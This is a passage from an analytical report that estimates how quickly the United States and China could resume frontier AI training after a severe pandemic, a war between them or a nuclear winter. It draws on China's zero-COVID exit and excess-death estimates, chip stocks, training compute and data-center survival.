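In late March 2022 officials in Shanghai began a lockdown that they had denied planning a few days earlier. It kept most of the city's 25 million people at home until June. Warehouses were full, but many people ran short of food because drivers lacked permits or were in quarantine. Some factories had their employees live on site, cut off from the city. The chipmaker SMIC kept most of its production going this way, but Tesla's car plant closed for about three weeks. In the second quarter the city's economy was 13.7% smaller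 than a year earlier. The national economy grew by only 3.0% in 2022, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China.

By then the government had good reason to prepare to reopen. An Omicron outbreak early in 2022 had killed more than 9,000 people in Hong Kong, mostly unvaccinated old people. In May, Cai and colleagues published a model that projected 1.55 million deaths if the mainland reopened unprepared, and they recommended safer ways to reopen. But officials continued to put money and staff into mass testing. In late November, after a fire killed ten people in a locked-down area of Xinjiang, protests spread to several large cities. On December 7 the government abruptly abandoned zero-COVID, in winter and with no fever medicine in many pharmacies. About nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks, according to official surveillance data that Fung and colleagues cite.

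### Counting the dead

The Chinese government reported about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths between December 9, 2022 and January 30, 2023. It counted only deaths in hospitals and has not released the complete death records that researchers would need to check the total. Researchers have therefore had to use indirect methods to estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years.

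The best-known estimate comes from Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*. They counted the obituaries that two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin published for current and retired employees. Deaths at the Beijing universities were 403% above the expected number in December and 56% above it in January. The team then looked at how often people in each province searched for words such as "crematorium" on Baidu, China's main search engine. They assumed that

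rise in deaths = rise in deaths in the reference region × (rise in searches ÷ rise in searches in the reference region)

where the reference region was the area around the universities. Multiplying each province's rise by its expected deaths gave a national total of 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or older in two months. The 95% range was 0.71 million to 4.43 million. The range is so wide partly because the estimate rests on just 203 university deaths, and retired professors are older and richer than most people.

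Fung and colleagues reviewed this estimate alongside three other national estimates, by Jha and colleagues, by Raphson and Lipsitch, and by Huang, Li and Yin (2023) in *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The per-person rates in the table are rough calculations.

| Estimate | Based on | Excess deaths | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, three months | Internet searches | 0.71 million | 0.5 |
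| Raphson and Lipsitch, cities only | Obituaries | 0.92 million | 1.0 |
| Jha and colleagues | Survey of families | 1.35 million | 1.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, ages 30 and over | Obituaries and internet searches | 1.87 million | 1.3 |

The highest and lowest estimates both relied on Baidu searches, and both teams expected around 0.7 million deaths in a normal month. The estimates differ almost entirely because the team with the highest one inferred a 144% rise in deaths from the searches, while the other team inferred a 32% rise.

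The few available local records support the higher estimates. Registered deaths were 174% above normal in one Shanghai district and 154% in one town, according to two studies that Fung and colleagues rated at low risk of bias. Xiao's team had estimated a 176% increase for all of Shanghai. In 2023 Zhejiang province briefly published its number of cremations for the first quarter, which was about 72,000 higher than a year earlier. The same rate across China would mean roughly 1.5 million extra deaths, not counting December. The true total was therefore probably between one and two million.

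*Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* cites a much higher figure of more than four million excess deaths by the end of 2022. That is hard to believe because China's official statistics show only slightly more deaths than usual in 2020–22. The estimate also used the 2015–19 average as its baseline, even though deaths were already rising as the population aged.

American deaths are easier to count because states register nearly all of them. About 10.1 million people died in the United States in 2020–22. If deaths had kept rising at their slow earlier pace, about 8.8 million people would have died, so the excess was roughly 1.3 million, or 4 per 1,000 people. *Excess death estimates compared with state-reported and observed COVID-19 deaths* (Reichbind, Mehari and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar figure of over 1.2 million deaths associated with COVID-19.

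The United States also did badly by the standards of rich countries. According to *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries*, about 636,000 more Americans died in 2019 than would have died at the average rates of 17 other rich countries. In 2021 the difference was almost 1.2 million.

China had few excess deaths before December 2022, and perhaps fewer deaths than normal. Huang and colleagues estimated that 1.48 million fewer people than expected died during the 35 months of zero-COVID, which is more than their low estimate of deaths in the wave that followed. Even if we ignore that reduction and assume one to two million deaths in the final wave, the American death rate over the whole period was about three to six times China's. At the top of Xiao's range, China's rate would be 3.1 per 1,000, still below the American rate. China's sudden exit from zero-COVID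 was a disaster, but it came after the virus had become less deadly and most people had received some vaccine. Delay saved many lives, and the government could have saved many more by using the time to vaccinate old people.

### Would the same hold in a worse disaster?

China's ability to restrict movement would help most in Catastrophe A if the disease spread no faster than the original coronavirus. The two countries' death tolls could then differ greatly, although the scenario assumes they are the same. If the disease spread as easily as Omicron, even China would struggle to contain it.

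The difference in public behavior would probably shrink in a deadlier pandemic. Many Americans resisted rules against a virus that killed well under 1% of the people it infected, but they would be much more afraid of one that killed a tenth of the population. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data to show that visits to American businesses fell by 60% in early 2020. Most people stayed away by choice, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall.

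Fear would also make it harder to keep essential workers at their jobs. In 2020 New York's grid operator had several dozen control-room staff live at work for weeks. China did the same with whole factories, so it has experience that would help it protect a fab or a data center. But in October 2022 many workers fled the closed-off Foxconn iPhone plant in Zhengzhou, partly because they feared a virus that was rarely dangerous to people their age. Soldiers might keep workers inside during a much deadlier pandemic, but they couldn't make frightened engineers do careful work.

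American medicine could matter even more than it did in 2020. A vaccine developed in eleven months would arrive before the halfway point of a two-year pandemic, and the first country to have one could send its specialists back to work. But a vaccine might take longer next time. Scientists had studied coronaviruses for years before 2020, and there is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of research.

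China's slow change of course would also be more dangerous. Governments will make mistakes in any new disaster, and the harm depends on how long they persist in them. Chinese officials had tied the leadership's reputation to zero-COVID, so few dared to suggest ending it. In the United States, people argued openly and the fifty states tried different policies, but that was not enough to produce a good result, since many people ignored advice that proved right.

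COVID-19 is weak evidence about a nuclear war because it left intact the power lines, factories and ports that China's fast restart depended on. Shanghai's food shortage may be the most relevant episode. People went hungry in one of China's richest cities, with plenty of food nearby, because officials had stopped the trucks. After a nuclear attack, fallout and blocked roads would stop deliveries on a much larger scale, so China's grain reserves would help only where it could deliver them.

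### Readiness since the pandemic

China's revised infectious disease law, which took effect in September 2025, bans officials from interfering with disease reports and protects people whose warnings turn out to be false. It is unclear whether doctors trust the law. The government has held no public inquiry into the first weeks in Wuhan or the deaths after reopening. In 2025 a court sentenced Zhang Zhan, who had already served four years in prison for reporting from Wuhan, to another four years on a similar charge. China has made more progress in medicine. It approved its first domestic mRNA vaccine in March 2023, which was too late for the wave of infections after reopening but gives it mRNA technology to use in the next pandemic.

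The United States has cut its public health agencies. The CDC has lost about 30% of its staff, according to CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported that, by a union's count, the agency had hired about one person for every six it lost to layoffs. The union also found around 50 programs that had money but few staff. Most of the programs ABC News named deal with chronic illness, smoking or maternal health, so the damage to outbreak response may be smaller than the total suggests.

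State and local governments have lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic funds since January 2025, according to Abramsky (2026), in *Experts Sound the Alarm*. Much of that was unspent COVID-19 money that health departments were using for laboratories and disease tracking. Departures in the summer of 2025 left the White House with no senior official in charge of pandemic preparedness, according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. Staff at the federal infectious disease institute were told to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. Congress has resisted some of the cuts. It rejected the administration's proposed health budget in 2025 and looked set to do so again in October 2026, according to Faust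 (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*.

The cuts to vaccine research matter most here because they affect the one area in which the United States clearly did better than China. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ended nearly $500 million in federal funding for mRNA vaccines. Madad's *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* calls this a dangerous reversal. Pfizer and Moderna still have their factories and scientists, so the United States could probably design a new vaccine as quickly as it did in 2020. Making hundreds of millions of doses before the trials ended would again require a government willing to pay for vaccines that might not work, and a public willing to be vaccinated. By October 2026 the country had recorded more than 4,000 cases of measles, which a cheap and very effective vaccine prevents.

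## How long each would take to regain frontier AI

A country can't train a frontier model until the slowest of its inputs is ready. The time it needs is roughly

T = max(chips, power, staff, order, permission) + length of the training run

where each term in brackets is the time until that input is available, and permission means a government decision to let AI use resources that other people need. The American lead in chips would settle the race only if chips were the slowest input.

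### How many chips a frontier model needs

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In practice an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, around 40% of its rated 16-bit speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the power draw of a whole data center at roughly twice that of its chips, so the site would need about 40 megawatts.

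A run of that size can produce a frontier model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Others may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10^26 operations and that its next large model might use 1.5 × 10^27. These are an outsider's guesses, but they are useful as high-end scenarios.

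The table compares the three sizes at two sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger data center at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1.48 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Time at Horinger | Time at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 MW | 36 days | 2 days |
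| 3 × 10^26 | 87,000 | 120 MW | 107 days | 6 days |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 434,000 | 610 MW | 536 days | 29 days |

The times assume that every chip is as efficient as an H100, so Horinger would probably be slower in practice. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for the site. If the site is at the bottom of that range and its chips are half as efficient as assumed, the smallest run would take about 160 days. Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing speed.

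It is less certain that Huawei's chips could complete a frontier training run, given that DeepSeek's attempt failed. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* considers whether that is technically plausible. If it is, China already has the software to train a large model without Nvidia.

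### How many chips would have to survive

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At the national shares given earlier, about 14 million of them were in the United States and 2 million in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted a similar 1.8 million inside China, plus another million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

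A 10^26 run therefore needs about 0.2% of the American stock or 1.5% of the Chinese stock. The true percentages are lower, because both stocks grew a great deal in 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in chips it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Broadcom ships enough chips for a run in less than a day and a half.

If a war destroyed 95% of China's chips, the remaining 100,000 would still be more than three times what the smallest run needs. They would have to be in one place, connected by a fast network, but engineers could move them there. With Nvidia's newer chips, the run would need about 160 racks weighing around 220 tonnes in total, which would fit on a couple of dozen trucks. Finding a building with enough power and cooling would be harder.

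Both countries would probably have enough chips for one training run after either Catastrophe A or B. Shortages of power or staff, or public disorder, are more likely to delay them.

### Experiments and broken chips

The final training run uses a small part of a laboratory's compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a company spends 64% of its compute on research to make models more capable, though the figure only illustrates how a company might report its compute use. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it used 64% of them for research, a year of that research would use as much compute as nearly 140 training runs of 10^26 operations each.

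A country trying to match a model that already existed would need much less computing. A team could repeat a method it knew worked if the training code, data and notes survived. If the experiments, failed attempts and final training together took ten times as much computing as one run, Horinger would need about a year, or two years if its chips were half as efficient as assumed. Colossus 2 would need about three weeks.

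A country with a surviving open-weight model might recover faster by skipping the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It could go straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 127 to 149. This suggests that the country could gain a lot from the second stage. However, Kaplan warns that heavy reinforcement learning on a weaker model may produce worse behavior.

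Chips would also fail during training. In 2024 Meta reported that 419 unexpected failures interrupted 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. About half involved faulty chips or their memory. With 29,000 chips, the same failure rate per chip would cause an interruption roughly every hour and three-quarters. Experienced engineers can restart from a saved copy within minutes, but a team that took an hour each time would lose more than a third of its running time.

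If all those faulty chips needed replacing, about 9% of the stock would fail each year. After t years, the number left would be

N(t) = N(0) × 0.91^t

At that rate, Horinger would still have enough chips for a 100-day run after nearly 11 years of constant use. At a rate of 20% a year, that would fall to less than five years. Epoch AI says AI chips generally last several years, but that the exact figure is controversial. Chips should last longer if they are switched off and kept dry, but cooling pumps and power supplies can fail too. ChinaTalk says Nvidia wouldn't service smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

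### Where the large data centers are

The five largest American sites are Colossus 2, New Carlisle in Indiana, Abilene in Texas, Prometheus in Ohio and Fairwater in Atlanta. Together they have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Any one of them could finish the smallest run in less than four days.

Some of these sites are close to probable military targets. Abilene has a bomber base, and some of Nebraska's data centers are near Omaha, next to the headquarters of American nuclear command. New Carlisle is in a mostly rural area and would be more likely to survive.

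An attacker would struggle to destroy all the large AI data centers. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them, totaling 15.7 gigawatts, most of them in the United States. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The five largest sites account for only 28% of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates in its methodology that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are small. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the database usually includes only sites that will reach about 100 megawatts once complete, so a site big enough for the smallest training run could be missing.

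China has fewer large sites. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: one in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and a Huawei site in Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. In a companion article, ChinaTalk assumes that Chinese developers have a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents.

The formula used for Operation Warp Speed's vaccine candidates also gives the chance that at least one data center survives. If each suitable site has only a 5% chance of surviving with usable power, that chance is 98% for the United States, with 80 sites, and 40% for China, with ten. China's ten is a guess, and sites in the same region could fail together, but having many sites clearly helps the United States. China would need nearly all the warheads it fires in a small version of Catastrophe B to hit the American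 sites on Epoch AI's list, while the United States could hit every large Chinese site with a few dozen.

### The case for each country

The United States has the frontier models, many more places to run them and a large lead in compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts that lead at nine to one, while Epoch AI's figures imply seven to one. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute might make a laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a seven-to-one lead would make research about 2.7 times as fast. Epoch AI found that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Any of them could supply the chips for a new model on its own.

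The best argument for China is that a training run needs few chips. If a few percent of China's chips are enough, the country can use its strengths in construction, electrical equipment and central direction. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centers of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, an American lead of only a little over two to one. Chinese companies routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year, and government policy is moving the industry inland. State telecom companies own a third of the capacity, so officials could easily take it over. Many Chinese data centers have empty space where engineers could install salvaged chips.

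A low requirement for chips would also make recovery easier for the United States, which weakens the case for China. China would regain frontier AI first only if the United States had enough chips but couldn't power them, protect them or find the staff to run them, or chose not to use them. That is possible, but China's own recovery would also have to succeed.

### A rough timetable

The ranges and percentages below are this report's estimates, based on the calculations above and the evidence in earlier sections. No published model supports them. Times are counted from the start of the catastrophe. The three milestones are "run", "train" and "make chips", and the last can include the use of any foreign supplies still on sale. Each percentage is the chance that the named country reaches the milestone first.

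| | United States | China | Likely bottleneck | Probable leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: run | Days or weeks | Days or weeks | Operators | Neither |
| A: train | 6 months–2 years | 1–3 years | Skilled staff | US, 85% |
| A: make chips | 2–5 years | 6 months–2 years | Memory and packaging (US), imported materials (China) | China, 75% |
| B: run | 1–6 months | 1–12 months | Power and public order | US, 60% |
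| B: train | 1–5 years | 2–8 years | Power and staff | US, 70% |
| B: make chips | 3–8 years | 3–12 years | Surviving fabs and memory | US, 60% |
| C: run | 6 months–5 years | 6 months–5 years | Food and public order | Neither |
| C: train | 4–20 years | 5–25 years | Food, then staff | US, 55% |
| C: make chips | 10–30 years or more | 10–30 years or more | Engineers and tools | China, 55% |

The "run" rows understate the American advantage because they count any existing model, and the strongest models are American. If nobody could unlock the strongest models, Americans might have to download a Chinese open-weight model or use a copy they already had.

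### Catastrophe A: the severe pandemic

Frontier models might never go offline for more than a few days, because the buildings and the grid would be intact. American laboratories would need enough healthy staff to resume training, but they would be aiming for a level they had already reached.

China would start further behind than comparisons of released models suggest. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored nearly 7 points higher than Fable 5.2, its best public model, on the company's version of the Epoch index. The best public scores on that version have risen by about 20 points a year since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the gap adds roughly four months to China's lag of six to nine months. The lower end of China's training range in the table assumes that its laboratories keep working through the pandemic.

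Ending foreign trade would hurt both countries but wouldn't change which one leads in training. Chinese companies could lose the million or so H100-equivalents they rent abroad, but the smuggled chips would still be in China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, about nine times Horinger's power. China would still have dozens of times as many chips as one training run needs.

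Trade matters much more for new chips. With trade, American purchases from Taiwan would soon outweigh China's head start in domestic production. Without trade, the United States would have to finish its own memory and packaging plants. China could keep producing until it ran out of Japanese photoresist, perhaps within a year. Both might then need three to six years to build a complete supply chain, with no clear leader. A later catastrophe would favor China more, because its memory industry is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

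To train a frontier model first, China would probably have to contain the disease while the United States lost key teams or closed its laboratories for two years or more. China's experience with COVID-19 makes containment believable if the disease spreads slowly. Even then, the United States would have its old models, so it could keep frontier AI even if China trained a new model first. Confidence in an American lead is therefore high.

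### Catastrophe B: the US–China war

Either country could run an open-weight model within a month or two, wherever staff, fuel and guards were in the same place, because a small cluster needs so little power. Training would take longer. The United States would probably have several undamaged sites, some with their own gas turbines. China might have one or none, and then engineers would have to collect chips and rebuild a cluster in an empty data center near a working power station. They could probably do that in a year or two once the region was calm, so the two countries' ranges overlap a lot.

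A complete loss of trade would cut the United States off from European transformers, photoresist and lithography parts. It could still train a model on the chips it had, so its estimated chance of doing so before China would fall only slightly, to around 65%. But making new chips might then take either country 6 to 15 years, and China would be about as likely as the United States to do it first.

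China could regain frontier AI sooner by buying chips from Malaysia, which has large AI data centers and a rail link to China through Thailand and Laos. If Malaysia stayed neutral and agreed to sell, a single freight train could carry enough chips to train a frontier model. American companies own or supply many of those chips and would try to prevent the sale, but they might have little influence after a nuclear war.

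Other changes could put China ahead in training:

- Chinese warheads destroy the Bay Area and Seattle, while American planners spare Hangzhou and Inner Mongolia.
- A frontier model needs 10^27 operations or more, and the only American sites that large are gone. This would hurt China too, so it reverses the result only if China has more chips left.
- American states fight over fuel and equipment while a Chinese government keeps control of a large region.
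- China has already stolen frontier weights and can improve them through reinforcement learning. Parrack notes that American laboratories are not on track to protect their weights against a state.

The first and third would have to be severe to outweigh the American advantages, but neither is far-fetched. Confidence is moderate.

### Catastrophe C: wider war and nuclear winter

For several years, few people in either country would think about training a model. The United States would enter the winter with more stored grain per person, and it would keep that advantage unless the soot was near the worst case or the grain stayed on Midwestern farms. If one country fed its engineers and the other lost many of its own to hunger, the first could restart AI years earlier.

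The American lead in chips matters here because few chips would survive and many years would pass before anyone used them. Suppose both countries lose 99% of the chips they had at the end of 2025. The United States would have about 140,000 left and China 20,000. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year for ten years, the numbers would fall to about 55,000 and 8,000. One run of 10^26 operations would then take 53 days in the United States and about a year in China. If the work needed ten times as much computing to allow for experiments, it would take about a year and a half in the United States and ten years in China, and more chips would fail in the meantime.

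This is why the table gives the United States a slight lead in training even though China may have more reliable power in the long run. If only 90% of the chips were lost, or most of them sat unused in dry storage, China would have enough chips and the lead would disappear. China would be ahead if it had one peaceful region with a dam, food and a few hundred computer specialists, and the United States had no such region. Whether either country had one could easily depend on where the bombs happened to fall.

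An early return of trade would help whichever country could reach undamaged suppliers first. Data centers in Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf might contain more working chips than either country. The United States would have closer ties to their owners, while China might have goods to exchange, such as transformers and tools. There is no good reason to expect either side to do better in that bargaining. Confidence in any prediction of which country would regain frontier AI first after Catastrophe C is very low.

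### Would a government put AI before food and housing?

A training run would use little energy compared with a whole country's needs. If it ran entirely on diesel, a 40-megawatt site would burn about 160,000 barrels in 100 days, less than American farms normally burn in one day. But the same electricity could give 400,000 people 100 watts each, enough for lights and a shared refrigerator. The training run would also occupy electricians who could be repairing homes and water pumps. Building a new data center would take far more labor and materials away from housing than using a surviving one.

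Running an existing model is easy to justify, since it could help doctors, engineers and officials while using only a few tens of kilowatts. The benefits of training a new one are less obvious. The American government would probably still have a working frontier model, so it might reasonably spend its resources on food and housing for several more years before training another. China would have a stronger reason to train, because its surviving models would be weaker and it would fear an enemy with better ones.

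China continued its nuclear weapons program through the famine of 1959–61 and tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union continued its own through the famine of 1946–47 and tested its first bomb in 1949. Both governments thought a rival's weapons threatened their survival. These cases suggest that hunger alone might not stop an authoritarian government from putting AI first, although both countries had working industries and no radioactive ruins to rebuild.

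An American company with its own gas supply might start training AI without federal permission, but a governor could divert the fuel to hospitals. If elections continued, voters would also punish leaders who seemed to care more about computers than about homes.

In Catastrophe A, there would be enough electricity for both homes and AI, so the priority each government gave AI would make little difference. In Catastrophe B, that priority could decide which country trained the next frontier model. For example, if American engineers were ready two years before Chinese engineers, but the US government waited four years longer than China's to approve the training run, China would finish first.
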